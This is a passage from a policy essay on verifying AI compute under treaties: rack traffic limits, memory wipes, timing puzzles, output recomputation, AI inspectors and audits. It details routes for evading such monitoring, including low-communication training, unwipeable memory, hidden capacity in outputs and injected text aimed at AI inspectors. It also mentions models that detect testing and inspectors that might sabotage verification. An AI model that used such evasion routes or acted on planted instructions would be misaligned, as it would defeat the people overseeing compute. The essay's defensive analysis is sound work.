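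Seferis and Fist's method would miss jobs that exchange almost no data while they run. Exchanging 100,000 updates for a trillion-weight model, at two bytes per weight, means moving about 200,000 terabytes. Researchers have cut such traffic about 500-fold for small models, but the same reduction here would still leave 400 terabytes, which a provider could easily notice. If developers could train the parts of a frontier model independently and join them at the end, there would be little traffic to detect. The method also relies on the identity checks to show that several accounts belong to the same customer. Seferis and Fist support it with reasoning rather than a trial on real cloud records, so "likely feasible" is a fair description for jobs that exchange data as they run, but nobody knows the error rate.

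### Plan A and data centres that only run models

Another approach is to limit the machines so that any unexplained computing is of little use for training. This is a central part of Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The project presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. *Executive summary*, an outside summary of the plan, describes a temporary worldwide pause on new training runs, probably enforced by verifying that declared data centres only run existing models.

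The plan is to limit network traffic, periodically wipe the chips' memory, and replay samples of the traffic recorded by network taps. A cryptographic proof could take the place of replay. In Cankaya's system for rival states, memory wipes and resource accounting similarly support the evidence from taps.

Plan A aims to leave as little as 0.1% of the world's AI computing unmonitored. Based on that figure, the reviewer who calculated the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for the plan proposed that the limits should aim to slow training on monitored chips about a thousandfold. Slowing it further would achieve little, because a cheater could then train faster on the unmonitored chips.

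These limits suit data centres that declare only inference. The medical company could not do its 29-day training run in such a data centre, but it could later use one to answer the hospitals' questions.

### Limiting traffic between racks

Copies of a model have to exchange gradients during training, but they need to exchange almost nothing when answering users. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) illustrates the difference with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Its gradients take up 1.34 terabytes at two bytes per weight. If a training step takes ten seconds, each copy has to send and receive more than 10¹¹ bytes per second. When answering users, a rack of 72 chips generating 10,000 tokens per chip per second needs to send only about 1.4 million bytes per second.

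In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposed using this difference, giving the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The limit does not prevent training inside a group. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would take about six years to do 10²⁵ FLOP but only about seven months to do 10²⁴, so the group's size matters as much as the speed of its connections.

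Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on four A100s in two servers. Training an eight-billion-weight Llama model sent about 2 GB per second between the servers, while text inference sent about 10 kB per second. They proposed a limit of 1 MB per second on this traffic. Generating images came close to the limit, with peaks of about 700 kB per second. Generating video produced less traffic because each clip took so long to generate.

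They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for many steps before exchanging an update. Exchanging updates every 500 steps cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still produced obvious spikes of 150 to 200 MB per second. Under a limit of 1 MB per second, sending 100 GB would take about 28 hours. The ordinary run lasted roughly an hour and a half, judging by its traffic, so the limit would have slowed even DiLoCo about twentyfold.

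The monitor in this test was software on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially spoofable. A treaty would need a physical limiter that the operator cannot bypass. This is a simple device that only has to count bytes, so the traffic can stay encrypted.

Modern racks have one network for exchanging data during training and another for prompts and answers. Plan A would physically remove the training network. The reviewer estimated that this would achieve little by itself, since the remaining network might carry about 1 TB per second per rack, compared with 4 TB for the one removed. The remaining network would need a limit too. At 10 MB per second, an update to a trillion-weight model takes about a day, even at one byte per weight:

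10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 10⁵ seconds ≈ 28 hours

A training step that normally takes ten seconds would then take ten thousand times as long. But low-communication training greatly reduces this slowdown. The training run for Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight model, exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold. The reviewer applied those figures to a trillion-weight model. Thirty steps would take five minutes to compute, and sending the compressed update of about 27 GB would take a little over 45 minutes. Training would be only about ten times slower, far short of the thousandfold target.

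Nobody knows whether this would work at the frontier. Covenant-72B used 20 copies of the model, and a frontier data centre would need thousands. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run so far at about 0.1% of frontier scale. That is somewhat reassuring today, but a ban on fast networks would give developers a reason to perfect such methods, which they have largely lacked while those networks were legal.

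### Wiping the memory

Memory wipes make low-communication training harder because a rack that works alone has to keep its updated weights in memory. Each compressed update is small, but over a long run the updates change most of the model's weights. If the verifier regularly clears the rack and lets the operator reload only approved weights, the operator has to send all the accumulated changes back in through the slow connection. For a trillion-weight model, that could take a day after each wipe.

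The verifier has to confirm the wipe without trusting the operator's machines. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes an early test of proof of secure erasure. In this method, the operator fills all of the memory with data that the verifier can predict, and the verifier then requests the contents of random locations. A machine that has kept other data lacks room for all of the verifier's data, so it cannot return the correct contents of every location.

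Sending the data in from outside would take two to three hours for a whole rack, so the machine generates it from a short random seed. It calculates a label for each location *n* from the labels of several earlier locations:

*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n*, *L*(*p*₁), …, *L*(*p*ₖ))

where *H* is a hash function and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the earlier locations. To recreate a missing label, a cheater would have to recalculate many of the labels it depends on. The verifier sets a deadline too short for that. In Amodo Design's test, a processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in the one millisecond allowed, and recreating a label took at least 65,536.

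Some labels are easy to recreate, so the machine calculates them only to reach the harder ones and then discards them. In one early configuration, filling 130 GiB of memory required calculating about 2,000 times as many labels as the memory could hold, which would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller sections and filling them in parallel made the process much faster. From tests on a server with H200 chips, Amodo Design estimates that wiping the working memory of one GB200 compute tray, a newer type of server, would take 43 minutes.

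Disks are far slower. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second averaged only about 160 MB per second and took more than an hour and a half to fill. At that speed, filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system would take over 24 hours. A co-author of Plan A suggests keeping disks outside the monitored racks. Amodo Design is considering this too, as well as writing to several disks at once.

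A 43-minute wipe once a day would take about 3% of an inference data centre's working time, plus the time to reload the model. Wiping every hour would take up most of the day. The operator must also wipe all connected memory at the same time, or it could save data by moving it between devices. This includes the network switches, which Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe. Amodo Design expects less than 1 GiB per system to be unwipeable, which is far too little to hold a trillion-weight model but enough for code or a small update.

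### Keeping spare capacity busy

Between wipes, a chip with spare capacity can still do undeclared work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending chips puzzles with deadlines. A chip that is busy with something else will tend to answer late. Some of the puzzles are matrix multiplications, which use the same circuits as AI work. The verifier can check the answers with little computation by using random combinations of rows and columns, much as in Freivalds' test. Another test measures whether data is in the chip's own memory or has to come from somewhere slower.

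The puzzles need no trusted counters or certificates, but Monfared and colleagues describe the results as statistical indicators rather than proof. Puzzles also waste electricity and take chip time from honest users. They make most sense for chips that are supposed to be idle. On a busy chip, the declared work would have to account for most of the capacity, and checking that again requires knowing how efficiently the work could have run.

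### Limiting what each computation can take in and send out

A limit on a rack's total traffic applies regardless of what the traffic contains. Two proposals from 2026 would instead limit individual computations. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, by Reuter and colleagues, defines a compartmentalised workload as one that divides into separate computations, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computing. These computations all start from the same fixed model and code.

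Answering users' requests fits this definition. A request of a million tokens is about 2 MB, and the answer depends only on that request and the fixed model. Training on a trillion tokens requires a million times as much input. An operator could divide the training into single steps, but each step would depend on the current weights and optimizer state. For a frontier model, these take up some 10 to 20 TB, several million times the size of the request.

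To check compartmentalisation, the verifier picks recorded outputs at random, and the operator has to reproduce each one from the fixed model and a small recorded input. The operator can do this on its own hardware, because the verifier needs only fingerprints and sizes, not the code, weights or prompts. This is a major advantage over ordinary replay. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their checks while doing a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed for the purpose. Their argument needs testing by people trying to defeat it, particularly on how often an operator is allowed to replace the fixed model. If the operator could replace it every hour without anyone examining the new weights, training could continue through the replacements.

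*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* focuses on the data that leaves the machines. All traffic passes through a device that belongs to the verifier and records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier later picks an output at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The recomputation can take place on the operator's machines inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or on the verifier's machines inside an enclosure that the operator controls. The operator can also use a zero-knowledge proof instead.

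An output that a permitted model predicts perfectly cannot carry a hidden message. If the prediction is imperfect, the room for a message is measured by the output's unexplained information, which is −log₂ *p* bits for a token that the model gives probability *p*. A token with a probability of one half contains one bit, and one with a probability of 99% contains about 0.015 bits. Cankaya's fleet of 200,000 chips would produce about 10¹³ tokens a day. At one bit per token, that would be about 1.25 terabytes of unexplained information a day, more than the size of a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight. At 0.015 bits per token, it would be about 18 GB a day, and smuggling out the same model would take nearly two months.

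A limit on unexplained output does not stop anyone from training inside the building, but it makes the result hard to use, because neither the new model nor large numbers of its answers can leave. It is also the measure here most clearly connected to a declaration, since an output counts as explained only if a declared and permitted model could have produced it. A forbidden use that needs only a few short answers would still fit within the limit.

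### Reinforcement learning and the cost to honest users

The most serious objection to traffic limits concerns reinforcement learning, in which most of the chips generate answers and relatively few adjust the weights. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that training would hardly slow without frequent memory wipes, highly accurate recomputation of outputs, and reliable proofs of how chips use their computing or memory.

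A bandwidth limit of 10 MB per second does not stop a rack from producing answers for training elsewhere. At two bytes per token, the rack could send out five million tokens a second, about seven times as many as Sarbakysh and Moskvin's example rack can generate. The limit does slow the return of updated weights, but an operator could send updates less often or change only a small part of the model. Recomputing outputs provides better protection, because an updated model's answers would not match those of the approved model. However, existing schemes tolerate some mismatches, and according to the same post, developers could probably exploit that tolerance.

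According to the post's estimate, stricter measures could probably delay training progress by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. These measures include accounting for more than 95% of the chips' computing and wiping memory every few minutes. Both are well beyond what anyone has demonstrated. The best chip-hour account of the medical run leaves 23% unexplained if the verifier assumes 50% utilisation, and a wipe takes 43 minutes even without disks.

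| Measure | Cost to honest inference | Main open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic limits | Small for text; slow model loading and possible delays for images | Reinforcement learning and low-communication training |
| Memory wipes | About 3% of working time for a daily 43-minute wipe, plus reloading | Disks, switches and the need for much faster wipes |
| Compartmentalisation | Recording inputs and recomputing a sample | Changes to the fixed model; no hostile testing |
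| Limits on unexplained output | The same, plus a device on every outside connection | Recomputation accurate enough to leave little hidden capacity |

Recomputation is easier if the model's numbers are exactly repeatable. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that making them repeatable slows its systems by about 5%. Loading models under the traffic limit is a harder problem, because a trillion-weight model would take a day to arrive. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, or sending the weights through a server where the verifier can confirm that the model is permitted. The server is the better choice, because an operator could use an unchecked burst to bring in newly trained weights. AI agents that watch a screen or control a robot would need a higher limit on incoming data, and every increase makes it easier to send in updates.

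Traffic limits are worth introducing first, since they are cheap and expose no secrets, and even a tenfold slowdown would matter. But they aren't enough to support a claim that a data centre cannot contribute to training. That also requires accurate recomputation of outputs, and probably memory wipes much faster than Amodo Design has achieved.

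## Judging the purpose of a computation that has been verified

Suppose the medical company has passed every technical check. Its records match the fingerprints, the sampled segments replay correctly, and the declared jobs account for nearly all the chip-hours. The verifier now knows what the chips calculated, but none of these checks tested the company's claim that the job was meant to help doctors diagnose disease earlier.

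### One computation, several purposes

A drug company might train a model to score molecules by how poisonous they are, so that its chemists can discard the dangerous ones early. Somebody who wanted a poison would use the scores to pick out the most poisonous molecules. The data, code, weights and scores would be identical in both cases. The two uses differ only in which molecules somebody decides to make after the computation has finished.

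A verifier learns even less about purpose from the label "inference". If the operator of Cankaya's 200,000-chip fleet kept one answer in a hundred as training material, it would collect about 10¹¹ tokens a day, roughly eleven times the text on which Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2. A verifier using replay and power measurements would correctly classify all of this work as inference. A company could also answer hospitals' questions in March with no other plan, then decide in June to train its next model on the answers. Its March declaration would have been true when filed. A declaration therefore has to cover what happens to stored outputs, and somebody has to keep checking after the job ends.

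Inference can also be a form of AI research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a study for MIRI, expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect. A chip helping to design a more powerful model would then be running an existing model to work through ideas and write code for experiments.

Sometimes even the full text of an answer isn't enough to tell whether giving it was allowed. One of Cankaya's sample treaty rules would forbid helping unapproved users in high-risk areas such as biological and nuclear technology. Under that rule, an answer that could lawfully be given to an approved laboratory would be a violation if given to anyone else.

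### What no program can decide

No program can examine arbitrary code and always decide correctly whether it can do anything forbidden. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The same limit applies to any property of what programs compute, as opposed to how they are written, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

To prove this, suppose there were a perfect checker for the property "prints a weapon design". For any program *Q*, we could write a program *P* that runs *Q* silently and then prints a weapon design. *P* prints the design only if *Q* finishes, so we could use the checker on *P* to find out whether *Q* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every *Q*, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

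This rules out a classifier that accepts all code, always gives an answer and never makes a mistake. A verifier can manage with less:

- **Restricted programs.** The verifier can refuse code that doesn't fit an agreed form, as Baker and colleagues propose for training. A single pass through a language model is also a restricted program, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always finishes. In principle, somebody could try every prompt. But with 200,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁵³ prompts of just ten tokens.
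- **False positives.** A checker can reject every program that it cannot clear. Some operators with innocent but unusual code would then have to rewrite or explain it.
- **Single runs.** The theorem is about everything a program might do on any input. To find out what it did in March on the recorded inputs, the verifier can re-run it and look.

A record of what the model actually did is therefore better evidence than the code alone.

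Even a perfect checker couldn't determine the intention behind a computation. The two lung-scan companies have identical code, data and weights, so the checker would have to return the same verdict for both, even though one works for hospitals and the other for a weapons project. The companies would differ in their contracts, their emails and what their employees knew.

### Evidence in the data, the answers and the model

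Inspectors could start with the training data. Scher suggests that once they know which data trained the model, they could test how much of it came from AI systems, which systems produced it and which subjects it covers. A treaty might limit computer code to 5% of the training tokens to stop a model from becoming good at AI research. In a dataset of ten trillion tokens, that would still allow 500 billion tokens of code. Such a limit makes a forbidden purpose harder to achieve, but complying with it doesn't show that the operator has no such purpose.

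Prompts and answers reveal more than the alternatives, which is why Cankaya chose them as the main evidence for a treaty system. Cankaya argues that a system able to catch an approved model doing forbidden work can also catch an unapproved model or covert training. Many AI companies already run classifiers on their customers' conversations. Scher thinks adding AI research to the list of forbidden uses would be a small step, but proving to outsiders that the classifier covers every conversation would be much harder.

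Gloria Z suggests requiring every request to pass through access controls, safety filters and an audit log, instead of reading users' chats. A certificate from a protected chip could then show that the filter ran, but not that it would recognise a forbidden purpose, particularly if a user had disguised the request.

Tests of the finished model can expose a misleading description. If the company's diagnosis model were excellent at designing AI experiments, the verifier would have good reason to ask why. Scher proposes looking for improvements that the declared computing and methods do not explain. But nobody can yet predict precisely what abilities a training run should produce, and newer models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Testers also cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Scher therefore treats a surprising score as grounds for further investigation.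 An unsurprising score is even weaker evidence.

The recipients are often easier to check than the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists customers' ownership, key personnel and stated purpose among the facts that cloud providers could collect. A stated purpose is only the customer's word, but other people can confirm who received the result. If the medical company names 40 hospitals, the verifier can ask those hospitals whether they use the model and what they pay for it. Confirmation from all 40 would be strong evidence of a real medical purpose, but it wouldn't rule out other purposes.

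### Evidence from plans and people

Large projects are hard to run without written records. A company that really intended to sell a diagnosis model would probably have budgets, correspondence with hospitals and meeting minutes from before the run began. Scher proposes that organisations keep such records and give inspectors a selection on request. Inspectors could compare them with code changes, job logs and the products the company eventually released, all of which a false set of plans would have to match.

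Scher also suggests that researchers submit their plans for review before they start. Forbidden research could then take place only if the reviewers made a mistake or the researchers bypassed them, and the researchers would find it harder to plead ignorance. Companies could also have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act similarly requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports. The employees' statements would cost little, but Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent adversary.

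Employees are the most direct source of evidence about intent, because some of them know what they were told to build. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. These three need less preparation than the technical layers. But the success of whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and the success of interviews depends on how well those accomplices can lie.

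The sampling formula gives a rough estimate of how the chance of a report depends on the number of people who know about a hidden purpose. If each of them has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 10% with five people and 64% with fifty. The real figures would probably be lower, because a company would choose its most loyal staff for such work and they would influence each other. AI could lower them further, because a project that once needed fifty people might need only five if AI systems did most of the engineering.

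Governments can encourage whistleblowers with money and protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that a treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question staff at a facility. Scher would also fund research into lie detection and use even weak signals to decide where to investigate. That seems risky, because researchers haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse better lie detection. A contract that contradicts a company's declaration is a better reason to investigate than an engineer who seems anxious in an interview.

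### AI inspectors

Inspectors who read a company's plans and code also learn its secrets, and they can't forget them afterwards. Lawfare argues that software is better suited to the job, because programmers can design it to retain and transmit only what the task requires. Both sides can also examine every byte of such software. OpenMined, a nonprofit, recently demonstrated this kind of mutual code inspection with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The argument holds for a small program but not for a large language model, because nobody can prove that the model's judgement is correct by checking its bytes. The two sides can, however, check a simple filter that limits what the model can transmit.

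Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built an inspector with such a filter. A language model works inside a trusted execution environment, where it can list, search and open the company's private files. The verifier asks it questions, and the filter allows only four answers: true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80, far too few to contain a model's weights. The company fingerprints every file before the session begins, so it cannot swap files in response to the questions. On the verifier's side, a second model breaks each broad question into simpler ones and combines the answers into a verdict.

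Rowstron tested the system on 21 published computer science papers, treating their public code as private. The verifier asked five broad questions about each paper. Rowstron then repeated the test, but gave the verifier a randomly chosen wrong paper each time.

| Question | Should the wrong paper change the verdict? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | Yes | 20 of 21 |
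| Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from the code? | Yes | 19 of 21 |
| Does the code seem complete and tested? | No | 6 of 21 |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | No | 4 of 21 |
| Is its cryptography correct? | No | 8 of 21 |

The system did very well on the first two questions. With the wrong papers, it answered "no" every time, so every verdict changed except the three that were already "no". On the other three questions, 18 of 63 verdicts (29%) changed although the code had not. Rowstron reports less than 20%, which is correct only as a share of all 105 verdicts, and describes the cases as borderline. Whether a job served medicine is much more like these three questions than the first two.

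A coding assistant with full access to the files disagreed with 11 of the original 105 verdicts or with the reasons for them, all on the last three questions. In one case, the inspection system had judged a project complete, but the assistant found that its source files were empty outlines. Both systems used the same Google model, so they may share other mistakes that this comparison did not reveal. Rowstron did not check every verdict by hand. The test only imitated the protected environment, and the model ran on an outside company's servers, which therefore received some of the code.

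Anthropic uses a different kind of inspector, an AI system called Clio, on its own customers' conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI assistants analyse the conversations and report how people use the company's models. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the system removes identifying information and extracts only general patterns. Anthropic compares this to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

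*What LLM Users Want* reports that Clio exposed errors in another automatic judge, Anthropic's safety classifier, by finding groups of conversations that the classifier had wrongly flagged and others that it had missed. A similar system could show a verifier whether most of the medical model's users ask medical questions. But a summary of general patterns would probably leave out a forbidden use that needed only a few answers. Such a summary also describes how customers use a model, which may differ from the company's purpose in building it.

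Any AI inspector has to read material written by the inspected party, which can try to influence the inspector. A file might contain text meant to act as an instruction, or a convincing false explanation. Rowstron accepts that the system cannot keep such text out. Both sides sign a record of the session, tied to the fingerprints of the files, so attempted manipulation leaves lasting evidence. This may strongly deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it is a much weaker deterrent between rival states, because the verifier receives only the short answers and the detailed record is encrypted so that only the inspected party can open it.

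The verifier can measure the inspector's failure rate in advance by hiding known violations in test files and counting how many it finds. Asking the inspector whether it sees signs of manipulation is less reliable, because it may already have been fooled. Using several unrelated models would also make it less likely that one trick fools them all. Scher adds that the verifier has to be sure the AI inspectors are not trying to sabotage verification.

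### Research restrictions as the hard case

The MIRI treaty would restrict chips and ban some AI research. Enforcing the research ban means judging purpose, because researchers use the same computers, programming tools and AI models for permitted and banned work. Scher leaves open which research to ban and describes 28 mechanisms that could support a ban. Eight target secret projects, twelve monitor declared organisations, five check how declared chips are used, and three keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher does not count five of the 28, including teaching researchers the rules, as verification in the usual sense.

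Useful research may need very little computing. Scher cites an estimate that developers used fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP, for around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. At its declared speed, the medical company's cluster could do that many operations in about four minutes, or 0.01% of its run. No method of compute accounting is precise enough to detect a diversion that small. A separate cluster of eight chips would also fall below the treaty's threshold of 16, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

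However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want to test its discoveries on a large cluster. Under the treaty, most large clusters would be monitored. Scher proposes that inspectors review the training code on those clusters for methods that are both new and relevant to frontier AI. Of the 28 mechanisms, this one best avoids the problem of intention, because inspectors don't have to work out what the operator wants. They do need a good list of the methods known when the treaty took effect, and they still cannot detect methods used only in secret data centres.

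For declared organisations, Scher favours automatic review of code and of what AI models are asked to do, with people stepping in only when necessary. A reviewer could report that a program contained a new training algorithm without revealing the algorithm. Human auditors could also work on site full-time, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. For secret projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections that a member state cannot refuse, but no state has ever requested one, so a treaty should not rely on a similar power.

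Probably thousands or tens of thousands of people do work that might need monitoring. Some proposals would put monitoring software on their work computers or make them work in secured rooms without personal devices. Scher warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Measures this intrusive might be justified for a small group doing the most dangerous work, but they would be excessive for routinely checking whether a company was really developing a medical product.

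### What an auditor can publish

An auditor inside the company can see far more than an outside verifier. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. It was not checking a declaration of purpose, but both tasks require judging what a company's work contributes to.

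Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were near 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it.

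The public can see these conclusions but not most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence to avoid helping other AI developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who saw everything.

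The access was still valuable, because METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

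Auditors can also publish unwelcome verdicts. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The conditions of these reviews have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal report for their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions that it notes.

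Secrecy is likely to be a greater problem when an auditor judges a job's purpose, because the plans and results that reveal it are often what competitors most want to see. A second auditor could examine the same material and publish a separate verdict. The first could also deposit a fingerprint of the full report, so a court could later confirm that nobody had changed the report. These steps might satisfy a national regulator that can punish a dishonest auditor, but a rival government would probably want its own people to see the evidence.

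Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors have enough to assess, since AI companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. Declarations of purpose can have the same fault. Suppose the medical company declares that it supplied the model only to 40 named hospitals. An auditor with full access to the company could disprove this by finding one other customer. It is hard to imagine a document that would disprove a declaration that the company wanted to help doctors.

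## Judging whether the work was useful

A company that sincerely wants to help doctors can still train a useless model. Suppose a mistake in the medical company's data preparation pairs every lung scan with another patient's diagnosis. The finished model would be worthless, but the run would take as many operations as a good one, and its power draw would look the same. Every replayed segment would match its checkpoint, and a zero-knowledge proof of any step would be valid.

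Replay and proofs cannot show whether a job was useful, because they only compare the output with what the declared program produces from the declared inputs. To judge usefulness, someone has to compare the output with something outside the computation, such as patient outcomes or the performance of last year's model. Depending on the kind of result, this comparison can take almost no resources or more than the job itself.

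### Results that are cheap to check

Formal proofs are the easiest case to judge. Mathematical proofs written in the programming language Lean can be checked step by step by a small program called the kernel. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version of the proof existed the next day. OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, so anyone can rerun the check.

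Finding a proof can take far more work than checking it. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to find its September 2026 result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Lean then confirmed that result too.

A person still has to read the statement that a Lean proof claims to establish. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. If somebody translated the conjecture wrongly, the result would be a true theorem about something else, and Lean would report no error. But reading one statement is far less work than reading a whole proof, as experts must when the proof is in ordinary prose. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*, which covers attempts at ten research-level problems, says correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

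The local smoothing proof was also unusually easy for mathematicians to recognise as useful. They had wanted an answer for 35 years and knew that a proof would also settle the restriction and Kakeya conjectures, two other central problems. Most jobs have no such standard to be judged against. Even a correct proof may be less useful than people hoped. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complains that another OpenAI proof introduces its main new idea deep in the paper and without comment. The proof has a Lean version, but Yuen says that version gives him no understanding.

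Software can be nearly as easy to check. If a job's purpose is to rebuild the lost source code of an old program, the verifier can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. The two versions may still differ on untested inputs.

A trained model needs to be tested on tasks held out of its training data. Suppose the medical model has 100 billion weights and the hospitals test it on 10,000 cases of 2,000 tokens each. At about two operations per weight per token, the test takes 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly one part in 2.5 million of the training run. One H100 could finish it in three hours. But the hospitals would still need to know whether doctors using the model diagnose disease earlier, and a clinical trial to find out could take years.

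The same approach works for research with a numerical goal. In Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce particular faults, such as deception, in small models. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a benchmark then tested whether the fix had worked. The best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls such problems "number-go-up tasks" and notes that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. There is no suitable number yet for some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

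Exploratory research often has no agreed test of usefulness, because part of its aim is to find out what to measure. Negative results are even harder to judge. One success shows that a training method can work, but a method that fails once might still work with different settings, more data or better code. A verifier might have to repeat the experiment many times to confirm that the method doesn't work, using more computing than the operator did.

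| Result | Check | Effort compared with the job | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run the kernel and read the statement | Tiny | Whether anybody needed the theorem |
| Rebuilt program | Run both versions on the same inputs | Small | Untested inputs |
| Trained model | Score it on held-out tasks | Small | Benefit in real use |
| Exploratory research | Ask experts, or wait | Varies widely | Whether it leads anywhere |
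| Negative result | Repeat the experiment with variations | As much or more | Whether a better attempt would succeed |

### Padding

A verifier cannot tell from a useful result how the operator spent its chip-hours. If a company declares a month of work on 10,000 chips and produces a valid proof, the verifier can confirm the proof in an afternoon but cannot tell whether finding it took a month or a day. If it took a day, the rest of the declared work might be padding, meaning operations that add no value.

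Padding undermines compute accounting and can also make a promise meaningless. A company that has agreed to devote a fifth of its computing to a good cause could meet the target by running experiments nobody needs.

Baker and colleagues say the hardest case is unused computation, which is work whose results the job never uses. The final output is the same with or without this work, so a verifier who compares only final outputs will miss it.

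The simplest test for padding is to look for duplicate jobs. If two jobs used identical code, data and settings, their fingerprints match and the verifier can ask why the company needed both. Fingerprints match only for exact copies, so the verifier also has to compare the jobs' contents to find near-duplicates. Some repetition is good practice, though. A researcher may run the same experiment five times with different random starting weights to learn how much the result varies, and four of those runs would look like near-duplicates.

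Code inspection can find calculations that never affect the output. Compilers, the programs that translate source code for a chip, routinely remove some of these. Calculations that affect the output without improving it are much harder to recognise. Research code contains many of them, because researchers add a component, find that it does not improve the results and leave it in.

The verifier can also compare a model's performance with what that much training normally achieves. For language models, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls roughly as

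*L* = *a* ÷ *C*^0.05

where *C* is the computing used, as long as the developer uses it well, and *a* is a constant. If half of a run were padding, the loss would be only 3.5% higher than expected. If a tenth were padding, it would be 0.5% higher, although a tenth of the medical run is about 690,000 chip-hours. The verifier's forecast would therefore have to be extremely accurate. If it were 1% too low, an honest run would look as though 18% of its computing had gone missing.

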